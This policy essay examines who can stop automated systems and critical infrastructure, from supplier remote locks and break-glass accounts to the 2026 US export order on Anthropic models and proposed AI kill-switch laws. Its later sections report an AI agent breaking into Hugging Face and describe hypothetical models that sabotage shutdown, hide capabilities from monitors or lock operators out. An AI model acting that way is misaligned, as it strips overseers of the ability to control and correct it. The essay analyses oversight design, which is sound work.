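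Anyone can open the envelope, but the seal ensures that other people find out, so the operator can act at once and explain herself afterwards. This is reasonable for an honest operator, but it does little to deter someone who doesn't expect to be there for the explanation. The emergency account should therefore allow only what an emergency is likely to require. It might let the operator keep the pumps off for longer than half an hour, but it shouldn't let her delete the logs or change the list of key holders.

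The account also has to work when other systems don't. If logging in depends on a server in another city, it will fail when the network does. The works also has to test the account. San Francisco had something like break-glass access when Childs left his sealed envelope with Tong, but Tong had only Childs's word for what was inside. It would have been better for a second engineer to open the envelope twice a year, log in with the password, and seal a new envelope.

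IEC 62443-3-3, an international standard for the security of industrial control systems, includes several provisions of this kind. Supervisor override lets a supervisor extend an operator's permissions for a set time or sequence of events, without the operator having to log out and back in. Dual approval requires two people to approve an action that could seriously affect the process. The standard advises against dual approval where people have to respond immediately to protect health or safety, as in an emergency shutdown. It has four security levels and requires supervisor override from the third level up and dual approval at the fourth, so equipment that meets only the first or second may offer neither.

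The standard also says that accounts needed for essential functions must not be locked out, even temporarily. Office systems often lock an account after a few wrong passwords. At a plant, an intruder who couldn't guess any password could use that rule to lock out every operator, leaving the whole shift unable to command the pumps. But without the lock, he has unlimited guesses. The plant can reduce that risk by letting those accounts log in only from a screen inside a guarded control room, and by raising an alarm after repeated failures.

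### Several people, one false display

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several employees had to approve the transfer, and they did. The thieves had tampered with an outside supplier's software, which the employees used to view and approve transfers. The software showed them a routine payment, but the instruction they signed gave the thieves control of the funds.

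The thieves didn't need to steal the approvers' keys or bribe anyone. A k-of-n scheme protects against a few dishonest people or stolen keys, but it relies on the honest holders knowing what they are approving. If they all use the same display, whoever controls it can get as many approvals as the scheme requires.

The same thing could happen at the water works if the duty operator asked two colleagues to approve closing the northern valve. All three might look at the same SCADA screen, see a contamination warning and agree. If an intruder had planted the warning, a fourth approver looking at the same screen would see it too. It would be better for one of them to phone a technician who has tested tap water in the district. Another could read the order on a small, separate display at the valve, which would show "close northern valve" even if the control-room screen showed something else.

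Approvers may also check less carefully because they expect the others to check. Giving each a different task partly helps, since whoever runs the water test then knows that nobody else is doing it. Separate tasks make approval slower, which is another reason to require several approvers only for orders that can wait.

### When a key holder leaves

A k-of-n scheme can become less reliable without anybody noticing until an emergency. Suppose the works still requires three of its five keys, but one holder has retired and another has lost her key. All three remaining holders must now be reachable, so the chance of reaching enough holders has fallen from 0.991 to 0.729.

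IANA guards against this by requiring every holder of a recovery share to prove once a year that they still have it. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* also lists a dozen backup holders ready to replace those who leave. Some members have still stayed a long time. A crypto officer who had taken part in ceremonies since 2010 explains in LACNIC's *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root* that they stepped down after noticing that only three of the original representatives were left.

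Taking a key back is harder than handing it out. The works can change a padlock or cancel a card, but it can't make a former employee forget a secret share. It could give the current holders new shares by choosing a new random polynomial with the same secret. The old shares wouldn't combine with the new ones, but three former holders could still combine their old shares to recover the secret. If three old shares may have survived, the works has to change the secret and reprogram every device that accepts it.

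The root key shows how much preparation such a change can take. ICANN made a replacement in 2023 but retired it because the hardware that held it was reaching the end of its support, according to Wessels and Arends in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. ICANN then made a second replacement on another manufacturer's equipment. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, lists the steps in order: create the new key, publish it in advance, switch to it, and only then revoke the old one. ICANN switched keys on 11 October 2026 and reported that the switch had gone to plan, although it was still assessing reports that some systems were affected. It intends to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

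A water works can follow the same order on a smaller scale. Its engineers would install the new credential alongside the old one, check that it works at every pump, and only then remove the old one. If they removed the old one first and had mistyped the new one, they would lock themselves out. They should cancel a stolen key at once, however, even if this leaves them short of key holders for a few days.

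The institutions that hold keys can disappear, just as people can. The neighbouring town may merge its water department into a regional company, or the government may abolish the public health office that held the fifth key. A named person may take her key with her when she leaves, and a key that belongs to an office passes to whoever takes over that office, even somebody the town has never heard of. The works could attach each key to an office, name a successor in advance, and move the key to that successor when a holder misses the yearly check.

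Whoever can replace the key holders can control the works without stealing a key. If the governor could dismiss three of the five by decree and appoint his own people, the scheme would not protect the town from him. The works could require three existing holders to approve any replacement and delay each change by a week, so that the governor could not replace holders during the weekend when he and the mayor are fighting over the valve. But this would also let three holders keep out a successor whom a newly elected council was entitled to appoint, much as Childs kept out his managers. The town would still need a court that could order the holders to hand over their keys.

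## The case for letting the supplier keep a key

One of the five keys at the water works may belong to a supplier a thousand miles away. The supplier is the company that makes or hosts the equipment, software or AI model, and it often has access to a plant from the day the plant opens, even if nobody there thinks of that access as a key.

One good reason to let the supplier keep a key is that it sees hundreds of plants, while the duty operator sees only one. Suppose a certain mix of muddy water and low flow makes the AI choose a bad chlorine dose once in every 10,000 days. A single plant would see the fault about once in 27 years, and its staff would probably blame the sensor. A supplier with 500 such customers would hear of a case about every 20 days. After two or three cases, its engineers might know the cause and could correct the program everywhere, before most customers had seen the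 fault.

The supplier may also be able to stop the program everywhere. When the operator presses the red button, she protects her own town, but 499 others are still connected to the same program. Telephoning them all at three in the morning would take hours, and some would have nobody on shift. If the AI runs in the supplier's own data centre, customers can disconnect from it, but only the supplier can shut it down. This matters most when a capable model has begun to act against its instructions, because it may be doing harm through connections unrelated to the pumps.

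The position is easiest to defend if the supplier can stop the AI but not the plant. If the fallback works, each town loses only a little electricity from a needless stop. But if the supplier stops the AI in all 500 towns at once, it relies on every fallback working.

### What the supplier can reach

A hosted model runs on computers that the supplier controls. The water works sends its readings over the internet and gets back a pump speed and a chlorine dose. The supplier can stop this by rejecting the requests or closing the account. It can also swap in a newer model under the same name. Staff may find that harder to notice than a stoppage, because numbers keep arriving. At the invented works, the supplier can write only to the two registers, so the PLC's limits hold whatever it sends. If it sends nothing, the heartbeat timer returns the plant to its stored defaults after eleven minutes.

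An installed model runs on a computer at the works. The supplier hands over a copy of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and the program can then run without an outside connection. If the works keeps it offline, the supplier can't stop it, repair it or see what it is doing. If the supplier finds a dangerous fault, it can only warn its 500 customers and hope they act. Many installed products still depend on their maker, perhaps through a licence file that expires, an update service or a login for support staff. A buyer has to ask about each of these before concluding that only the works can stop the program.

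Equipment with a remote maintenance link may contain no AI. A motor drive, a bus or a solar inverter can have a modem through which the maker reads diagnostics and sends new firmware, the software stored in the device. Replacing the firmware gives more control than sending any single command, because it can change all the rules the device follows, including whether it responds to the switch on its front panel. New firmware cannot override a switch that physically disconnects the device, which is another argument for the extra wiring.

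### Inverters that stopped in November 2024

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and grids use. The IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) calls it the "brain" of a solar installation and notes that modern inverters usually have a network connection. China had about 80 per cent of the world's inverter manufacturing capacity in 2025.

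In November 2024, some owners in the United States found that their inverters, made by the Chinese company Deye, had stopped working and showed a message telling them to contact their dealer. Sol-Ark, an American firm whose own inverters use Deye technology, said other sellers had imported these Deye-branded units without authorisation. According to The Washington Post's *Chinese-made solar inverters could be weaponized against U.S., experts say*, a commission that advises Congress on China later said Deye had disabled several devices during a contract dispute.

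In heise online's *Photovoltaics*, Deye denies controlling the devices remotely. It says that only "a few inverters" showed the message, and that an authorisation check inside each inverter triggered it automatically. Its contracts forbid distributors from selling models in the United States that lack American safety certification, and it says it built in the check to prevent unsafe use. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* reported that inverters with no internet connection kept working. Either a command from China or an automatic check that has to contact a server could explain this, so it doesn't settle whether anyone at Deye switched the inverters off.

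The difference matters less to an owner than it might seem. Even if nobody at Deye sent a command, the company had built in a check on who may use the device and chosen the criteria. Households then lost the use of equipment they had paid for because of a dispute over who was allowed to sell it. A supplier can hold a key in the form of a rule that takes effect automatically.

The larger fear is that a hostile government could switch off many inverters at once. In a May 2025 story carried by TechCentral, Reuters cited two unnamed people who said American experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters, which could let someone bypass a utility's firewall. US Department of Energy laboratories then inspected about 30 inverters. *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (pv magazine, 2026) reports that the laboratories found two cases where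 communications differed from the documentation and judged both unintentional and non-malicious.

That is only partly reassuring, because if one inverter in twenty had a hidden radio, a random sample of 30 would still contain none of them about one time in five. An attacker also may not need a hidden radio, since the documented maintenance link can do much the same job. *60 Hurts per Second*, by the security company Bitdefender, describes flaws in the online platforms through which Solarman and Deye manage solar plants. Bitdefender estimates that these platforms cover 195 gigawatts of capacity. The flaws would have let an outsider use the supplier's remote access, though the paper does not describe an actual attack.

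Reuters also quoted experts who thought that controlling 3 to 4 gigawatts could cause widespread disruption to Europe's electricity supply. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese firms, estimates that Chinese-made inverters connect more than 200 gigawatts there. If both figures are roughly right, an attacker would need to control at most 2 per cent of that capacity.

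### The trains that would not start

In 2017 the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered 11 Impuls trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia. Four years later the railway invited bids to overhaul them, and SPS, an independent workshop, won the contract over Newag. SPS took the trains apart and reassembled them, but could not get them to start.

According to RailTarget, SPS tried to tow one of the dead trains with a working one, and the working train stopped as soon as it was coupled up. Another Impuls stopped in similar circumstances at a workshop in Szczecin. With more than half its trains of this type out of service, the railway had to change its timetable and find replacements. Newag said that a "safety system" was blocking the trains, but RailTarget reports that 20,000 pages of documentation didn't mention one.

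SPS faced a contractual penalty for each day of delay and hired Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers. Spider's Web's *Polski producent pociągów pozywa hakerów. Firma ma tupet po tym co robiła* (2026), an article openly hostile to Newag, summarises what the group reported finding in the trains' software. One mechanism counted the days a train had stood still and immobilised it after too many. Another used GPS to detect when a train was at an independent workshop and locked it there.

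Newag's white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?", 2025) states that the company never introduced anything intended to cause breakdowns or to keep competitors from servicing its trains. Newag argues that it had no motive, since maintenance is only about 5 per cent of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. It says the railway never bought the control software or a licence to use it, and that SPS commissioned an illegal break-in when it could have asked for a licence. It also says that tampering with a train's control system endangers passengers, which is a fair concern about any outsider's changes to safety equipment.

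The white paper nevertheless accepts that the work on the control system allowed SPS to start the trains and finish the overhaul. That makes a purely mechanical fault unlikely, but it doesn't prove that Newag meant to punish independent workshops. No court had ruled on that when Spider's Web covered the dispute in March 2026. By then Newag had brought two civil cases against SPS and the researchers. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) describes the Warsaw case, in which Newag seeks more than 6.4 million złoty for alleged copyright infringement and unfair competition. In Gdańsk it seeks more than 5.1 million złoty, mainly for damage to its reputation. Poland's competition authority has opened an inquiry into Newag's practices, though Newag says the same authority declined to open a case in 2022.

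In both accounts, the operator was locked out. The researchers say the maker hid a lock in the trains, while in Newag's account the railway took delivery of 11 trains that it could not restart after an overhaul without software it had never bought. The reported mechanisms were inside the trains, so the railway could not have avoided them by disconnecting a modem.

### A bus inside a mountain

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses in 2025, one from the Chinese maker Yutong and an older one from the Dutch maker VDL. Its staff drove them into a disused mine, where the rock kept out stray signals, and examined how the buses communicated. They found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and run diagnostics, and that this access included the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the maker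 could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive software updates over the air.

The test showed that Yutong could stop a bus remotely, but Ruter did not report that it had ever done so. A mechanic can cut the connection by removing the SIM card, which leaves the bus running but ends remote repairs. The VDL bus can never be repaired remotely, so a fault in its software remains until somebody visits the depot.

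### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, received a letter from the US government at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), the government cited "national security authorities" and issued an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department, which administers most of the country's export controls. Those controls have long treated releasing restricted technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which probably explains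 why the order covered foreigners already in the country.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. The Bridge Chronicle's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Tools* reports that businesses, individual subscribers and software developers lost access at the same time, and that blocking only some users would have been technically complex and legally risky. Anthropic's other models kept working.

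Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government imposed the controls after a partner company, which CNN identified as Amazon, found what it said was a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other companies' public models had similar ones. On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos to some "trusted" American organisations (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Customers had been without Fable for about nineteen days.

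Suppose the AI at the invented water works ran on Fable 5 and normally saved the town 30,000 dollars a year in electricity. With a working fallback, the town would have lost about 1,600 dollars in savings over the nineteen days. Without one, it would have needed somebody who could dose chlorine by hand that evening. An office that uses AI to draft letters could have switched quickly to another Anthropic model, but engineers would want to test a replacement on the plant before letting it set a dose. At Yokkaichi, the program only made recommendations for six months before it moved the valves itself.

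Customers didn't have to do anything wrong for this to happen, and Anthropic didn't want it. A town may have every reason to trust its supplier and still depend on whoever can command that supplier. Reuters quotes experts making the same point about China, where the law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence agencies. A European town that buys its AI from California and its inverters from Ningbo, where Deye is based, has in effect given keys to two foreign governments.

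Supporters of supplier keys can answer that the public sometimes needs this, because one letter could stop a dangerous model within hours. That argument depends on the judgement of the officials who write the letter, and it belongs with the proposals for shutdown laws. It doesn't help a town decide what to do when its supplier receives such a letter about a model that was dosing the water correctly.

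### Taking the help without depending on it

The water works can keep much of the benefit by dividing the supplier's powers. It sends its readings out through a one-way link, so the supplier's engineers can look for faults at any time. They may also stop the AI whenever they think it's necessary. But the modem for repairs and new firmware has no power until the duty operator turns a key switch, which keeps it on for an hour. New firmware goes to one pump first and to the others a week later. These restrictions delay fixes, because an urgent repair has to wait for someone to turn the key, and the other pumps keep a known flaw for an extra week.

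Several other remedies are available, and they work against different problems.

| Remedy | Supplier withdraws a hosted model | Supplier sends a stop command to equipment | The software already contains a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running without the supplier | Works | Works once the link is off | Doesn't help |
| Contract terms | Compensation, perhaps | Compensation, perhaps | Compensation, if the owner can prove it |
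| Code in escrow | Only if it includes the model | Too slow | Helps engineers remove it |
| A second supplier | Works if staff have tested the change | Protects part of the equipment | Protects part of the equipment |
| Limits on foreign remote access | Doesn't restore the model | Works against foreign suppliers | Doesn't help |

Running without the supplier is the most useful of these, and the works can test it by unplugging the outside connections for a day while the supplier's engineers are on hand. The test may reveal a licence check or a distant login server that nobody knew about. If the works wants to keep the AI running as well as the pumps, it has to install a model on its own computer, pay for the hardware and maintenance, and accept that updates will arrive late. It may be able to afford this for a narrow program that chooses two numbers. A small town could hardly run one of the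 largest language models this way, even if the supplier agreed to hand over the weights.

A contract can list what the supplier may disable and how much warning it must give. The notice period should depend on the reason, because a supplier that discovers a dangerous dose should stop the AI immediately, while one that hasn't been paid can wait 90 days. The contract should also forbid any licence check that stops the physical process, and require the supplier to disclose every remote link. The CISA guide gives similar advice about AI features in equipment. Newag reasonably points out that the Polish rail regulator had repeatedly told railways to settle access to software and documentation when they buy trains.

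But a contract mostly provides money after something has gone wrong. Suppliers charge more if they accept liability for a town's water, and many contracts excuse a supplier that is obeying a government order. A 90-day notice clause wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running past 12 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of their AI users. Such controls might let a supplier keep serving some customers under a similar order, but they would do little for a town abroad.

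Under an escrow agreement, a neutral company holds a copy of the supplier's source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. The copy is useless if it's out of date, or if the engineers lack either the tools to turn it into working firmware or the cryptographic key needed for the device to accept it. The works therefore has to pay someone to regularly rebuild the software from the deposited copy and load it onto a spare device. Even then, a release may take weeks, which is acceptable when a supplier goes bankrupt but far too slow when a tank has six hours of water. For an AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights. Suppliers of the most capable models would be reluctant to leave the weights with anyone who might let them be stolen, and an export order could forbid the escrow agent to release them to a foreign town.

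A second supplier, like a second sensor, helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the first, and two American AI companies could easily fail together. In the same month as the Anthropic order, the White House asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, to limit its upcoming GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI complied. The works would also have to connect and test two systems, train its staff on both, and secure two points of access.

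The IEA has estimated the cost of buying inverters from another supplier. Shipments for large solar farms in the main EU markets cost about 13 dollars more per kilowatt than in China, or around 75 per cent more. Because the inverter is a small part of a solar farm's cost, this makes the whole project just under 2 per cent more expensive, adding about 1.3 million dollars to a 100-megawatt farm that costs 76 million. Homes and small businesses would pay 3 to 4 per cent more for a system with the common string inverter, and around 20 per cent more with some other types.

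Governments have begun to make this choice for the buyer. Lithuania has restricted the remote control of inverters since May 2025 and extended the rules to existing installations in May 2026, so some owners have to refit equipment they already had. Restricting the supplier's access costs less than replacing the hardware, but someone closer to home then has to do the maintenance that the manufacturer did remotely.

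Other governments have tried to control which inverters are bought. The European Commission has barred EU-funded projects from using inverters from countries it considers high-risk, including China. The ban starts in November 2026 for projects connected to the grid and in April 2027 for those that aren't, according to S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026). The IEA expects the ban to miss most rooftop systems, even though an attacker could do as much damage through many small inverters as through a few large ones. The United States has taken a broader approach. Its communications regulator has added foreign-produced inverters to a list of equipment it considers a security risk, according to SunSpec, an industry body. An inverter generally counts as foreign unless it was made in the United States and domestic parts account for at least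 65 per cent of the total cost of its parts, so the listing covers German inverters as well as Chinese ones.

Laws based on the supplier's country don't take the key away from a domestic supplier. Newag, for example, is a Polish company, and its customer was a Polish railway. The American businesses that lost Fable 5 in June 2026 had bought it from an American company, and their own government had sent the letter.

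## The case for a state power to order a shutdown, and the case against a central switch

The letter that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 relied on export law, which is meant to keep technology out of foreign hands. Several American legislators instead want a law written for AI emergencies that would let an official order a company to stop a dangerous model. This would be a kill switch in the strict sense, which stops the AI without shutting off the pumps. Opponents argue that a model running in thousands of places has no single switch, and that if someone built one, others would try to take control of it.

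### Why a company might not stop its own model

The red button at the water works protects the town only from its own AI. An AI agent can break into the computers of an organisation that has no contract with the agent's maker, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The victim can defend its own network, but only the company running the agents can stop them at the source, and that company may have reasons to wait.

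Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told USA Today why a company might not switch off a data centre. Doing so stops everything running there, including work for customers who have done nothing wrong, so the company risks lawsuits and lost business. If nobody can penalise the company for failing to act, he said, using the switch "wouldn't necessarily be rational".

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a model is about to do $10 billion of damage, mostly to outsiders. The expected damage is $100 million. Stopping the model for a day would cost the company $20 million and its customers $30 million, so stopping is worthwhile. But if the courts would make the company pay for only 5 per cent of the damage, it would expect to lose $5 million by carrying on and $20 million by stopping. A fine of $20 million a day for defying an order to stop would raise the expected cost of carrying on to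 $25 million, so the company would do better to obey.

Congress could get a similar result by making companies pay for more of the damage. In this example, the company would stop the model without being ordered to if it expected to pay for more than a fifth of the damage. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. But lawsuits come after the damage, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns.

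Officials may have the opposite bias. A minister could lose her job for failing to stop a disaster, but she wouldn't have to pay for the customers' $30 million in losses if she stopped a harmless model. Supporters of a state power therefore have to show that the law would restrain the official as well as the company.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, argues that this is the reason to write the rules in advance. In an opinion article, he called the June directive a "blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies". He wrote that it had no defined thresholds and offered no option between inaction and a shutdown felt around the world.

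### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced their bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) reports concerns that the bill was a knee-jerk reaction to that one incident. But the draft is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure.

The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply only to a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system, or a product containing one, whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at ordinary cloud prices. It must offer that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates must also have earned a combined total of at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Department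 of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

The bill would not ordinarily cover a utility that uses such a model, because the utility sells water or electricity and doesn't offer the model to anybody. It also wouldn't cover the makers of most narrow control programs. A program that moves two valves, like the one at Yokkaichi, is unlikely to have taken anything near $100 million of computing. The bill would affect the water works only through its supplier, and only if the works' AI ran on one of the largest hosted models.

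Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down altogether. They would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. The bill lists four kinds of incident, all of them outside structured testing:

- the model, or someone else, sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the model down;
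- the model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
- the model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires anyone to have been hurt. The bill's examples of lost control include a model that disobeys its operator "in a context relating to critical infrastructure". If the AI at the water works kept setting chlorine doses after the operator told it to stop, that could justify an order affecting every customer of the same model, even if she had already solved the problem in the town by pressing her red button.

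Because of its exception for testing, the bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, the incident its supporters most often cite. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during an internal test of a model OpenAI hadn't released.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order through the director of CISA. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determine that a covered incident had occurred. Neither official consulted could veto the order. The president can dismiss all of these officials, so they are more like the five town employees who owe their jobs to the mayor than like independent key holders.

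When writing the rules on what companies must be able to do, the department would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It would also have to consider a graduated set of measures, from slowing a model down or disabling one of its capabilities to suspending it or shutting it down. These measures include moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version, which a water works would need. The clause on emergency orders doesn't repeat these duties. It requires only that the action be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A careful Secretary would presumably consider what else would fail, but the clause doesn't require it.

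A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights and activity records, and notify operators and users as far as practical. The bill doesn't require the notice to arrive before the model stops. At the water works, the first sign of a shutdown might be the heartbeat timer running out after eleven minutes.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives neither right to a town that has lost its model. It also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one, so a model could remain off long after engineers had repaired it.

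Fines would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. The higher fine would ruin a company that only just met the revenue threshold, since it earns about $1.4 million a day from its technology. A company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might find it cheaper to pay the $20 million than to comply while it argued its case. The department could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

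### The other proposals in Washington and California

| Proposal | Who could order a stop | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee in late November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | In a House committee; its authors are discussing changes |
| AI Emergency Button Act | In the Senate version, the company itself | Senate fast track blocked on 16 September; House bill introduced on 24 September |
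| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nobody; it calls for standards | Introduced on 15 September |
| California executive order | Nobody yet; a panel will study the idea | Signed on 18 September |

The FRONTIER Act comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Crowell & Moring, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if this presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". That wording would cover unreleased models, which the Kill Switch Act might not, and would allow an order before anything had gone wrong. The Secretary would also have to rely more on judgement, because an imminent risk is harder to verify than a past incident. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December.

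John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, would leave the decision to shut down to companies. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he asked the Senate to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks. Kennedy rejected the committee as a further delay. His bill would ensure that a switch existed, but would leave open Vermeer's question of whether a company would use it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that Tom Kean Jr, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name eight days later.

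The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would ask NIST for guidelines on how organisations can track the AI agents on their networks, verify who built them and monitor what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill doesn't create a switch, but it may matter as much to a water works as the more dramatic bills, because an operator can't disconnect an agent that she doesn't know is there.

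California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a panel of experts to draft a guide to AI safety and to consider emergency shutdown as one option. About two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required companies to have kill switches (The Indian Express, 2026). California companies don't yet have to install them.

In early December, none of the federal bills looked certain to pass. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ended on 3 January 2027, after which unfinished bills must start again. Democrats will then control both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and they have elected Lieu chair of their House caucus. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement on which ideas could become law, and President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

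### Britain's refusal and Australia's power of last resort

In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill-switch amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and the government rejected it. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion article by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, summarises the government's argument that Britain can't simply turn AI off, and that blocking access to a model at home wouldn't stop people from building or misusing it elsewhere.

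The second reason is sound if the aim is to stop an attacker abroad. It is weaker if the aim is to protect a British water works from the model that sets its chlorine dose, because blocking the model in Britain would protect the works. The better objection in that case is that the works can disconnect the model without waiting for a minister.

The TechRadar article also cites Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which requires suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess risks, secure their systems and report serious incidents, but doesn't mention a red button. However, Article 93 of the Act lets the European Commission ask a supplier to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a supplier that refuses. European law therefore gives the Commission something close to a central shutdown power, though it is more like a product recall than an emergency stop.

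Australia has an emergency power over critical infrastructure that applies whether or not AI is involved. Parliament added it to the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 in December 2021. The responsible minister can use it if a cyber incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, affects a critical infrastructure asset, and creates a material risk of serious harm to the country's stability, defence or security. The minister can use it only if no other regulatory system offers a practical and effective response.

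The minister can then direct the operator to act. If the operator is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident and a direction wouldn't work, the minister can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cyber-security agency, to intervene. Its staff may change software on the operator's computers or disconnect them from the network. The prime minister and the defence minister must agree to the intervention. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days, and the minister must make a new one to extend the action beyond that.

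Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the Australian law requires two more ministers to consent, not just be consulted, and it makes the government reconsider after a fixed time. But it also lets outsiders change equipment they may never have seen. An intelligence officer who disconnects a server at a treatment plant may understand networks but not how the plant handles chlorine. The law partly guards against this by having the government turn to the operator first. It applies mainly to large assets. It normally covers only water utilities with at least 100,000 connections, so the invented town of 40,000 people would be too small.

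The two measures would help in different emergencies. Australia's law could be used to regain control of a plant after an intruder locked out its operators, even if the intruder's AI ran overseas. The American bill could stop a hosted model from attacking many plants at once, but it doesn't provide anyone to repair the plants.

### No single machine to stop

Vermeer told USA Today that stopping AI in a building or a single data centre could be "trivially easy", because somebody can pull a plug, cut the power or block the internet connection. Stopping it globally, he said, might mean shutting down the internet. Many arguments about kill switches go wrong because one side is thinking about a single site and the other about the whole world.

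Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explained to the same newspaper why the global task is hard. An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools. If OpenAI cuts off its model, the harness can send the same task to Anthropic's model, then to Google's, then to a Chinese one. He estimates that the harness takes 20 to 30 lines of code, which can sit on several computers anywhere on the internet.

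The Kill Switch Act deals poorly with such a replacement. An order goes to the company "at issue" after an incident involving its technology. If the harness moved to a second company's model, the Secretary would apparently have to wait for another covered incident and write another order. Companies could tell each other which accounts to suspend, but the bill doesn't require them to.

Congressman Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written wouldn't affect open-weight models, according to an article on his website. Anyone can download and run these models, and their makers can't recall them. If the department decided that, under the bill, suppliers must also be able to shut down models installed on customers' own computers, they would have to keep a remote lock in every copy. A water works that had bought an installed model to avoid depending on its supplier would then depend on it again.

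*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026), an opinion article against the bill, describes a rogue AI that changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. The article treats this as science fiction. If it did happen, an order from Washington would not make the company any more able to shut the AI down, which it would already be trying to do. The company would need a way to cut the electricity or the network by hand, like the relay behind the red button. The department could require this in its rules, and that might do more good than the power to order a shutdown.

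Supporters can argue that a switch would be useful even if it didn't stop every copy. The June directive, a single letter, removed two of the most capable hosted models from general use within hours. If only a few companies can run models able to cause a disaster, stopping one of them may leave an agent with a weaker model that fails at the attack. This argument becomes less convincing as downloadable models improve, because the replacement may then be good enough to carry out the attack.

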